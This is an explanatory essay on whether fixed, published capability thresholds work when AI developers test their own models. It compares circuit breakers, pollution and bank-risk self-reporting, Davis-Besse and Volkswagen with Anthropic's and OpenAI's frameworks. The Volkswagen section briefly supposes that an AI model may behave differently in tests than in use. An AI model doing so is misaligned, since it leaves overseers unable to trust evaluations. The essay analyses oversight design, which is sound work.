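# Can fixed, published alert thresholds govern AI deployment when developers measure their own models?

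## What is an alert level, and who measures, declares and responds?

An alert system divides danger into steps, called alert levels, and assigns a response to each. Someone measures a quantity, compares the result with values or descriptions published beforehand, and announces the current level. Other people then carry out the assigned response. Stock exchanges use such systems to halt trading, and governments have used them to warn of terrorist attacks. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own scales, in which they typically promise to put certain protections in place before releasing a model found to have a certain dangerous ability.

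The company that makes the promise usually also tests the model, reads the results and decides whether the model has the ability. A positive answer costs the company money and may delay it while competitors sell. This matters even if nobody cheats, because tests of AI models leave room for judgement, and a company can settle each doubt in its own favour without noticing. How far this weakens the promise depends on which parts of the alert system the company controls.

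### The parts of an alert system

Any alert system has seven elements, whether or not its designers thought about all of them:

1. The quantity, meaning what the scale is about: the fall in a share index, say, or the risk of an attack. What people can measure is often only a stand-in for what they fear.
2. The instrument, which is the gauge, test or procedure that produces a reading. A reading is the result that someone compares with the scale.
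3. The threshold, the value or description at which one alert level gives way to the next.
4. The person or body that takes the reading.
5. The person or body that declares the level. A declaration is the formal decision that the danger has reached a level. It is separate from the reading, because an official can hold a high reading and still decline to declare.
6. The prescribed response, the action that the scale requires after a declaration.
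7. The person or body that may change the rules, including the threshold itself.

A threshold is fixed and published if it was public before the measurement and the party it binds cannot change it alone. A self-measured trigger is a threshold whose crossing depends on the tests and judgement of the party it binds. Gaming means changing the reading, or the rule for interpreting it, without changing the danger it is meant to measure. Whoever controls an element of the list can game the system there.

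### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock markets run an alert system that leaves almost nothing to judgement. It tracks how far the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. An index company recalculates the index all day from the prices at which the shares trade, and anyone with a data feed can read it. Traders collectively set those prices, but no single broker or exchange decides the level of the index. The thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The declaration is a formality in which the exchanges send out halt messages once the index crosses a threshold. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading across all the markets for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any hour ends trading for the day.

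The thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent date from 2012, and the market first reached one of them in March 2020, when it fell 7 per cent on four days. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission made the rules permanent, reports that more than 9,000 shares and similar securities stopped trading on time on those days, as did the great majority of some 900,000 series of options. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began and were cancelled.

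The exchanges propose rule changes, and the Commission decides on them after publishing them for comment. When the New York Stock Exchange asked in July 2021 to make the system permanent, the Commission opened proceedings because the exchange's plan for testing the halts included no continuing review of the design and did not oblige the exchange to take part in tests. The Commission approved the request in March 2022, after the exchange had added both.

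Fixed thresholds can still be set at the wrong level. The first version of the rule, which the Commission approved in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older share index, fell by 250 points and again at 400. In early 1997 the Commission approved an increase to 350 and 550 points. That October the rule halted trading for the first time, after a 350-point drop that amounted to only 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and the Dow then fell to the second threshold. The Commission later approved percentage thresholds in place of points, starting at 10 per cent. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 the market dropped 9 per cent and rebounded without triggering a halt, and the present, lower thresholds followed two years later. The thresholds were arguably too low in 1997 and too high in 2010. Each correction was made in public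 after the event, and needed approval from the Commission, which does not trade.

It is less clear whether the halts do any good. The exchanges studied their own system, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded that it had calmed the market. The SEC accepted that the halts had worked as designed and had apparently done no harm, but called the evidence of a calming effect "not conclusive". A trigger can be sound even when the value of the response is doubtful, and in this case the operators judged their own system more favorably than the regulator did.

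### The colour-coded terrorism scale

The United States ran a different kind of alert system from 2002 to 2011. In the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), President George W. Bush set up five "Threat Conditions", from green for a low risk of terrorist attack through blue, yellow and orange to red for a severe one. Risk included both the probability of an attack and its gravity. Officials were to judge it without a measuring instrument, by asking how credible each piece of intelligence was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences might be.

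The levels were public, but the scale had no threshold that an outsider could apply. Yellow stood for a "significant" risk and orange for a "high" one, but the directive gave no rule for telling them apart. It said the choice of level would "rely on qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". Intelligence agencies supplied the information. The Attorney General declared the level at first, and from 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security did so, normally after consulting other senior officials. Responses could vary, because each federal department wrote its own protective measures and the scale was binding only on the executive branch. It was voluntary for states, cities and companies. The President could change the rules by issuing another directive, as he did when he transferred the power to declare the level from the Attorney General to the Secretary.

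GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had not written down its procedures for assessing intelligence or for raising and lowering the alert level, so the auditors had to rely mainly on interviews and questionnaires. Officials told them the process was "inherently judgmental and subjective". The level had been yellow since the system began, except for five periods at orange. Most of the federal agencies that answered the auditors' questions kept security high all the time and had few measures to add when the level rose to orange. Many agencies and states first heard of a change from the news media.

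By 2009 a task force appointed by Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had found "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system", as quoted in Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*, which gives the findings more fully, includes the complaint that the level was easier to raise than to lower. An official who wrongly lowers an alert faces serious consequences, which may be why the members wanted the level to return to normal automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. They also wanted written criteria for changing the level. In 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts meant to carry more timely and detailed information, according to APCO International's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

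The vagueness had some merit. As GAO noted, a specific public warning can let terrorists change their tactics or targets, and a published threshold for intelligence might do the same. The task force also credited the scale with prompting police forces, fire departments and companies to work out in detail what they would do at each colour. Levels with responses were enough for that planning, but without a threshold, nobody could show that the Secretary had declared the wrong level.

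### If-then commitments in AI

AI developers' scales rest on what Holden Karnofsky (2024), in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development if necessary to get them ready. Karnofsky had helped develop the ideas in 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published fairly detailed versions when he wrote the primer. A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out such commitments, with capability thresholds and the protections for each.

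Karnofsky works through the case of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "tripwire" is the ability to guide a malicious person, step by step, so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model.

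Both requirements are safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Both are needed here because the usual protection, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, fails in two ways. Users can get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks"), and anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training entirely.

Because of this weakness of refusals, developers have to test what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Such a test is called a capability evaluation. A model that declines every question about pathogens may know a great deal about them, so a test that records only the refusals would produce a low reading for a dangerous model. Testers therefore have to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by removing the refusals, supplying tools or giving the model many attempts. This is called elicitation.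 Unlike a share index, an AI reading depends partly on how hard the tester tried, so a low score can mean either that the model is incapable or that the tester didn't try hard enough.

Developers also have to choose what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the main candidates. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model can have harmful abilities and a larger one only benign ones. A direct estimate of risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the best guide, but AI lacks the long record of failures that lets aviation regulators set limits of that sort. Most frameworks use capability as a compromise. Some capability measures are general, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete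 at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Others, such as Karnofsky's tripwire, concern a single danger.

His tripwire is described in words, and someone has to decide when a model meets phrases such as "substantial chance". A prudent developer would start to respond before that point, and the early-warning margin is how far below the threshold the response starts. Karnofsky's version is to pause further development once there are signs that a model is approaching the tripwire. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese framework with an explicit margin, which sets "yellow lines" for early warning below the "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

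### Fixed is one property, independently measured is another

The if-then formula specifies a capability and a safeguard, but not who decides whether the model has the capability. Zhang and colleagues recommend to Chinese regulators that developers announce their tests, thresholds and planned safeguards in advance, then run the tests on their own models at set intervals. Everything in such a scheme can be public and settled beforehand except the test results.

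It is easy to run these two properties together, because the best-known alert systems tend to have both or neither. The table separates them.

| | Reading from outside the party that the system binds | Reading by the party that the system binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, published threshold** | Circuit breakers: a public index and triggers that need the regulator's approval | An AI developer's safety framework: a published capability threshold and the developer's own tests |
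| **No fixed, published threshold** | US share trading in October 1987: a public index, but no market-wide trigger for a halt | The terrorism scale, as it bound the federal executive: public colours, and officials' own judgement of the risk |

The 1987 crash shows the difference between a measurement and an alert level. Anyone could watch the Dow fall on 19 October, but no rule fixed the point at which trading across the markets had to stop. The 1988 rules added that threshold, using the same measurement.

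The AI entry doesn't quite fit its cell, because a company that voluntarily adopts and publishes a framework can usually also rewrite it. In that case, the threshold is fixed only for as long as the company leaves it alone. Karnofsky expected that regulators might come to enforce if-then commitments, which would prevent a developer from changing the threshold by itself. But the developer could still be the only one measuring its models. Solving that problem requires something else, such as an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator with continuing access inside the company, much like an employee's.

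### Why fix a threshold in advance?

Setting thresholds in advance is appealing partly because strong safeguards against weapons misuse or theft take a long time to build, and a developer that knows what will require them can start early. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for setting thresholds before development, and adds that safety decisions are likely to become ad hoc without them.

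A threshold set early also binds the decision-maker before the temptation arises. Before any model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, it is easy to agree that such a model should not go on open sale, but agreeing is much harder once the model is finished and customers are waiting. Karnofsky makes a related point about politics, that people who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what should happen if it arrives.

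Outsiders can also check whether a published threshold is followed. If the index is down 7 per cent in the early afternoon and trading continues, anyone can see that the exchanges have broken the rule.

Self-measurement largely preserves the first of these benefits, since a company can prepare for a threshold no matter who does the measuring. It weakens the binding, because even when the threshold is fixed, a developer can still argue about whether the test was realistic or whether a borderline score counts. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Self-measurement weakens the public check most. When a powerful model is on sale without the promised safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the developer broke its promise or measured the model below the threshold, unless it also discloses how it got the result in enough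 detail for others to dispute it.

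## What happened in other fields when the party bound by a threshold supplied the reading?

Regulators in other fields have for decades let the regulated party take its own readings, often because that party owns the equipment and the regulator lacks the staff to measure. In a few cases, somebody later obtained a second measurement and compared the two. Reported pollution in Chinese cities jumped by about a third when the government automated the monitors. Large banks' losses exceeded their own risk estimates far more often when the banks were short of capital. An American nuclear plant's leakage indicator was green while acid ate through the top of its reactor. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests.

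### Chinese cities and the "blue-sky day"

From 2000, China required its main cities to publish a daily air pollution index from 0 (clean air) to 500 (the worst). A day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". City governments measured three pollutants, averaged each one's readings across their stations and over 24 hours, and converted each average to an index value. The highest of the three became the day's index. On bad days it was usually the value for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across).

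Officials' careers depended partly on the count of blue-sky days. Between 2006 and 2010, a city scored the full 20 points for air quality if the share of blue-sky days in the year (p) was above 85 per cent, and nothing if it was below 30 per cent. In between, the score was 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%, so each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. To call itself a "national environmental protection model city", a city also needed a share of 80 per cent from 2003 and 85 per cent from 2007, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, a study of 37 large cities. A city that reported a pollution index of 99 instead of 101 gained a blue-sky day, and nobody independently checked the figure.

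Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, found that Chengdu had 52 days just under the pollution limit in 2007 and none just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

Some cities really did close factories or restrict fuels to reach their targets, so a pile-up of days below the limit doesn't prove cheating. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) tests for a sudden drop in the number of days right at the limit, which is harder to explain innocently. A city can make its air cleaner, but the weather makes pollution too unpredictable to keep just under the limit. In honest data, then, days just above the limit should be about as common as days just below it. The test statistic is θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋, where f₊ and f₋ are the densities of days immediately above and below the limit. It should be close to zero for a city that reports honestly and negative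 for one that changes readings just above the limit to fall just below it.

The published index was unsuitable for this purpose because the formula that converts concentrations to index values has kinks that can produce a jump even in unmanipulated data. Ghanem and Zhang instead obtained and tested the unpublished daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For PM10, 61 cities (55 per cent of the sample) had a statistically significant drop at the limit, while 50 did not. Five or six cities would be expected to show such a drop by chance. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, the other two pollutants, showed no comparable pattern, and cities had little reason to falsify them because they seldom prevented a day from counting as a blue-sky day.

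A second test compared pairs of similar cities under the same weather. Suspicious reports were most likely on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents had no particular reason to doubt a favourable number.

The cities may have been able to lower their reported averages without inventing any readings. The rules accepted a daily average for particles based on only 12 hours of valid measurements, against 18 for the gases, so a city could have discarded its worst hours and blamed faulty equipment. Ghanem and Zhang suggest this as a possible method but did not observe any city using it. They call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements to compare with the official ones. Their test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every day's reading, since this would shift the whole distribution and leave no gap at the limit.

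Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of the blue-sky days reported each year in Beijing resulted from manipulation.

### Taking the monitors away from the cities

The central government later automated the monitoring, which let researchers check the earlier figures. Cities made the change on different days, so a national shift in weather or industry could not explain a jump that followed each city's own date. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher, which means the old figures had been about a quarter below the new ones. Some of that gap may come from a change in how the stations measured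 pollution, though there is no obvious reason why honest error would favour the cities so consistently. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, presumably because people learned that the air was worse than they had been told.

After the stations were automated, the city environmental bureaus still ran and maintained them. The environment ministry reported that spraying water near the sensors was a common trick. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings fell suspiciously low.

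So in late 2015 the ministry hired six private firms to operate nearly all the national stations from 2016. To keep each firm from growing close to local officials, the ministry assigned it two groups of cities scattered across several provinces. The ministry also paid the firms itself, a sensible precaution given that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat under-reported factories' pollution while the factories chose and paid them.

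Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities got round this arrangement too. They could not pay the firms for monitoring, but they could give them other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. Before the reform, a city in the sample had a 12.5 per cent chance in any quarter of having a contract with a given one of the six firms. Afterwards, that chance rose by an additional 16.6 percentage points for the firm that ran the city's own monitors. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders would be under 58, and so still young enough for promotion, at the next round of appointments.

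After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell, while satellite estimates for the same places did not change. Local officials also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly calculate that these contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in the cities that signed them. The range is wide, satellite estimates are much less precise than ground monitors, and the cities that signed contracts were more polluted to begin with. Still, it is difficult to think of an innocent reason for only the station readings to improve just after a city gives the monitoring firm business.

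### Banks' estimates of their own trading risk

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose a lot of money in a day, so regulators require it to cover part of that risk with capital, which is roughly the shareholders' own money. The amount required depends on the size of the possible losses, which the bank estimates itself under the internal models approach.

The traditional measure is value-at-risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $50 million at 99 per cent confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the rules from the late 1990s, regulators scaled this figure up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by √10, and then multiplied the result by at least three. A one-day VaR of $50 million became about $158 million over ten days, which led to a capital requirement of about $474 million when multiplied by three. Each dollar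 a bank took off its VaR therefore reduced its capital requirement by more than nine dollars.

The bank has plenty of room to lower the dollar figure it reports. It must choose how many years of past prices to use, how volatile to assume each asset is, and how closely to assume different assets move together. Reasonable experts can disagree about all of these choices.

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, knew this and added a check that does not rely on the bank's opinion of its own model. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tells supervisors to look at the past year, about 250 trading days, and count the "exceptions", which are days when the loss was bigger than the VaR. The count puts the bank in one of three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and nothing happens. Five to nine is yellow (amber in the current text), and the supervisor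 asks for an explanation and will usually raise the multiplier. Ten or more is red, which almost certainly means that something is wrong with the model.

Even a perfectly accurate model will sometimes fail the test. If each day has a 1 per cent chance of an exception and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 8.1 per cent, and the chance of four or fewer is 89.2 per cent. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8 per cent of the time, or about one year in nine.

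The table extends the calculation to models that understate risk, using probabilities from the Basel Committee's current rules, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (covers 99% of days) | Covers 98% | Covers 97% | Covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber, 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red, 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

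No single threshold separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. With a threshold of five exceptions, one bank in nine with an accurate model is penalised, while almost half of the models that cover only 98 per cent of days still pass. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single threshold and left a middle zone in which the supervisor asks questions before acting.

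A bank can lower its capital requirement by using a model that covers 98 per cent of days instead of the required 99. If trading results follow a bell curve, such a model understates the correct VaR by about 12 per cent and cuts the requirement by the same proportion. The bank would stay in the green zone in 44 years out of 100. In most of the others it would land in amber, where the lowest surcharge raises the requirement by about 13 per cent. The Committee chose the surcharges to bring a faulty model back up to the 99 per cent standard, so a bank at the bottom of the amber zone then faces about the same requirement as an honest bank. It also faces extra scrutiny, but it keeps whatever it saved before anyone noticed.

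The test itself can also be too lenient. A trading desk earns fees and commissions as well as gains on its positions, and the fee income makes trading losses look smaller than they were. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks in their study tested their models against profit figures that included such income, and that this can let a bad model pass. The Committee had anticipated the problem in 1996 and urged banks to develop a second test that excluded this income and used what the previous evening's positions would have earned if left unchanged. The current rules require both tests and use whichever gives more exceptions.

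### Were the banks' errors honest?

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, close to that rate, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The Swiss bank UBS had 25 exceptions in one quarter.

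A crisis can produce this pattern without any dishonesty, because models built on calm years underestimate losses in volatile ones. Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether a bank's own finances mattered, after allowing for the bank's usual performance and for whatever affected all banks in the same quarter. They found that when a bank's equity (the shareholders' stake, relative to its assets) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Honest reporting shouldn't produce this result, because a bank that takes more risk when it is weak should report a higher VaR and still exceed it only one day in a hundred.

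The traffic light offers a way to test whether the weak banks simply had worse models. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would move it into the yellow zone and bring higher charges and closer supervision. A bank that has just crossed that line already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from another exception. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. They argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between four exceptions and five. Reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility when a bank was short of equity, as it would if the bank were choosing gentler assumptions.

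This evidence doesn't directly show any bank changing a parameter, and 16 banks is a small sample dominated by one crisis. But the banks had a large incentive to under-report their risk. In 2008 their capital charge for trading risk averaged $1.67 billion, about half of what they paid out in dividends. A bank that under-reports also saves capital while it is scarce and faces the penalty some quarters later, when capital may be easier to raise.

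Banks' estimates of loan risk show a similar bias, even without crisis-sized swings in daily prices. Germany let banks use their own models to estimate how many borrowers would default, and Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that the estimates used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans assessed with these models defaulted more often than other loans, yet the banks assigned them lower risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a loan requires. Behn and colleagues also found that the banks charged higher interest on these loans, so it seems that someone in the bank knew they were riskier, although the estimates given to the regulator did not reflect this.

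Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler, more transparent rules would work better than more elaborate models. The Basel Committee moved partly in that direction in December 2017 with the output floor. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets (the sum on which its capital requirement is based) cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure that the regulator's standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must hold capital against $72.5 billion. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, but it doesn't make the model more accurate, and it sometimes raises the capital requirement of a bank whose low estimate was right.

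### Nuclear plants and the hole at Davis-Besse

An honest reading can also miss the danger. Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has supervised power plants through a colour-coded system called the Reactor Oversight Process. Every quarter, plant operators report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the rate at which cooling water leaks from the reactor system. Published thresholds determine whether each indicator is green, white, yellow or red. A published table, the Action Matrix, sets the Commission's response to the colours, from routine inspection of a plant that is entirely green to an order to shut down. A plant that leaves green gets more inspections, which operators would prefer to avoid.

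In addition to using the operators' numbers, the Commission stations inspectors at every plant to look at equipment, read maintenance records and investigate problems that no indicator covers. Each finding receives one of the same four colours, according to how much the problem adds to the risk of an accident, and goes into the same matrix. A plant with perfect indicators can therefore lose its green status because of an inspector's finding.

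In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles on the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. They found a cavity in the head about the size of an American football. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had corroded through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

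The indicators had given no warning. Leakage had risen but remained well below the limit in the plant's licence, so the leakage indicator stayed green. It measured only how much water escaped, so even an accurate figure could not show what the water was doing to the steel, and someone had to inspect the metal directly.

For years the company left boric acid deposits on the reactor head, and the Commission's inspectors at the plant did not follow up the signs of corrosion. In 2001, after nozzles cracked at other plants, the Commission pressed operators to examine their own. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for this examination by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the Commission tightened its requirements for examining reactor heads. In 2006 the company acknowledged that employees had given the Commission false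 information about earlier inspections of the head. Even direct inspection had therefore relied partly on the operator's account of its earlier inspections.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

In the Volkswagen case, the instruments accurately measured the right quantity, but the cars behaved differently during the test. Car makers in the United States test their own vehicles in a laboratory and certify that emissions are within the legal limit. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the driving pattern of the official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Running them fully all the time would have used more fuel, reduced performance or required more maintenance, which the company wanted to avoid.

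Engineers from West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation. The European Union has since added road tests to the approval of new cars.

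### How far the comparison with AI goes

Self-reporting did not corrupt every reading. Fifty Chinese cities, including Shanghai, showed no suspicious gap in their PM10 figures, and in the calm years before 2007 banks had so few exceptions that they were probably overstating their risk. Bias appeared mainly where a true reading would have made the reporter lose something it badly wanted to keep. Cities doctored readings of the pollutant that reduced their count of blue-sky days and apparently left the others alone. Banks' reports were least reliable when capital was scarce, which was also when regulators most needed to know the risk. An AI developer's record of candid evaluations may therefore be weak evidence of how it would read a result that could block an important release, especially if it had little to lose by admitting the earlier results.

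The remedies suggest that changing how something is measured helps less than one would hope if the incentive to distort the reading remains. Chinese cities lost the ability to choose their numbers, then lost control of the monitoring stations, and some still found a way to reward the people operating the sensors. The output floor lets a bank keep its model but reduces what it gains by skewing the results. This requires a standard formula, however crude, for calculating the floor, and AI regulators have no such formula for how dangerous a model is.

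Most of what is known about these cases came from a second measurement of the same thing. Satellites estimate particles in the air, a bank's losses are known in dollars the next day, and outside inspectors can cut into a reactor head or hold a probe to an exhaust pipe. A dangerous capability in an AI model, however, may have no agreed unit. Two competent teams can test how useful the same model would be to a bioterrorist and disagree about what they should have measured, let alone the result.

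Waiting for events to test a threshold doesn't work either. A bank's model makes 250 predictions a year, each checked against the next day's trading, yet the traffic light still misclassifies one accurate model in nine. Nobody wants to calibrate a threshold for biological weapons by counting attacks, and a year without one would be weak evidence that the threshold was in the right place. Ghanem and Zhang's statistical analysis is also hard to repeat for AI. They had ten years of daily figures on one scale with one cut-off, whereas AI developers publish a few evaluations of each model and often change the tests between models.

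Volkswagen's deception may be the closest parallel, because an AI model, like Volkswagen's cars, can behave differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to distinguish tests from normal driving, and investigators could look for that software. An AI developer might also distort a reading deliberately, but a model might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

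AI is easier to check than any of these in one respect, because a trained model is a file that can be copied exactly. Yesterday's air can't be measured again, and a trading portfolio changes by the hour. An outside tester could repeat the developer's evaluation on the identical model months later, provided the developer kept the file and was willing, or obliged, to give access to it.

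## What do AI developers' thresholds say, and who decides that one is crossed?

Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, the company's employees test its models and its executives decide whether one has crossed a threshold. OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches its highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a comparable promise until February 2026. It now commits to a delay only if it is well ahead of its competitors or if they are also taking strong precautions. Either company can rewrite its own framework, and Anthropic put five new versions into effect between February and July 2026.

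### The versions in force

Anthropic's current policy appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It is the ninth version since September 2023.

The latest version of OpenAI's framework that is public seems to be the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. According to its late-September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer practice of writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run.

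OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and the announcement linked to the 2025 framework. That framework contains no safeguards for the Critical level and only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified some. The announcement described the safeguards OpenAI thought necessary, so OpenAI seems to have filled the gap on the same day it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

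OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to new laws in California and the European Union. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### The two frameworks side by side

| Element | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons; opportunity for AI systems to commit sabotage; ability to automate research | Ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself |
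| Instrument | Evaluations and other evidence, which Anthropic does not fix in advance | Automated tests with scores set in advance, followed if necessary by "deep dives" such as laboratory studies |
| Threshold | Descriptions in words | Descriptions in words, at two levels: High and Critical |
| Who takes the reading | Anthropic's own experts | OpenAI's staff, plus outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available |
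| Who declares the level | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, whose recommendations top management can reject |
| Prescribed response | A company plan for each threshold; a promise to delay only under certain competitive conditions | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
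| Who may change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the same two executives and after consulting an outside trust | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes |

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for biological weapons in similar terms. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives such people "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful".

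OpenAI has cybersecurity thresholds, but Anthropic does not. OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing, and the table of thresholds in version 3.4 leaves them out. A model as skilled at hacking as Astra would therefore not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds through that skill alone.

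### From a test score to a declaration

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each of its automated tests, a score at which a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the scores in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can declare that the model has or has not crossed the High or Critical threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group also exercises "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

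There is good reason to allow judgement here, because the automated tests measure only proxies for the danger. OpenAI also treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. If the group were bound by the scores, it would have to clear a model that scored low but still worried the experts. But judgement also lets the group decide that a test was unsound and discount a high score. The framework's section on measurement gives no values for the indicative thresholds, so an outsider can't use it to work out which scores should have led to a declaration.

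Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required itself to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. This rule was useful for a company that measures its own models, because ambiguous results counted against the company and gave it a reason to test properly.

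Version 3.4 has no such rule. The threshold for automated AI research, for example, counts as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so an ambiguous result leaves the model below it. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes it has crossed any threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its experts write the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside trust in the table above, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

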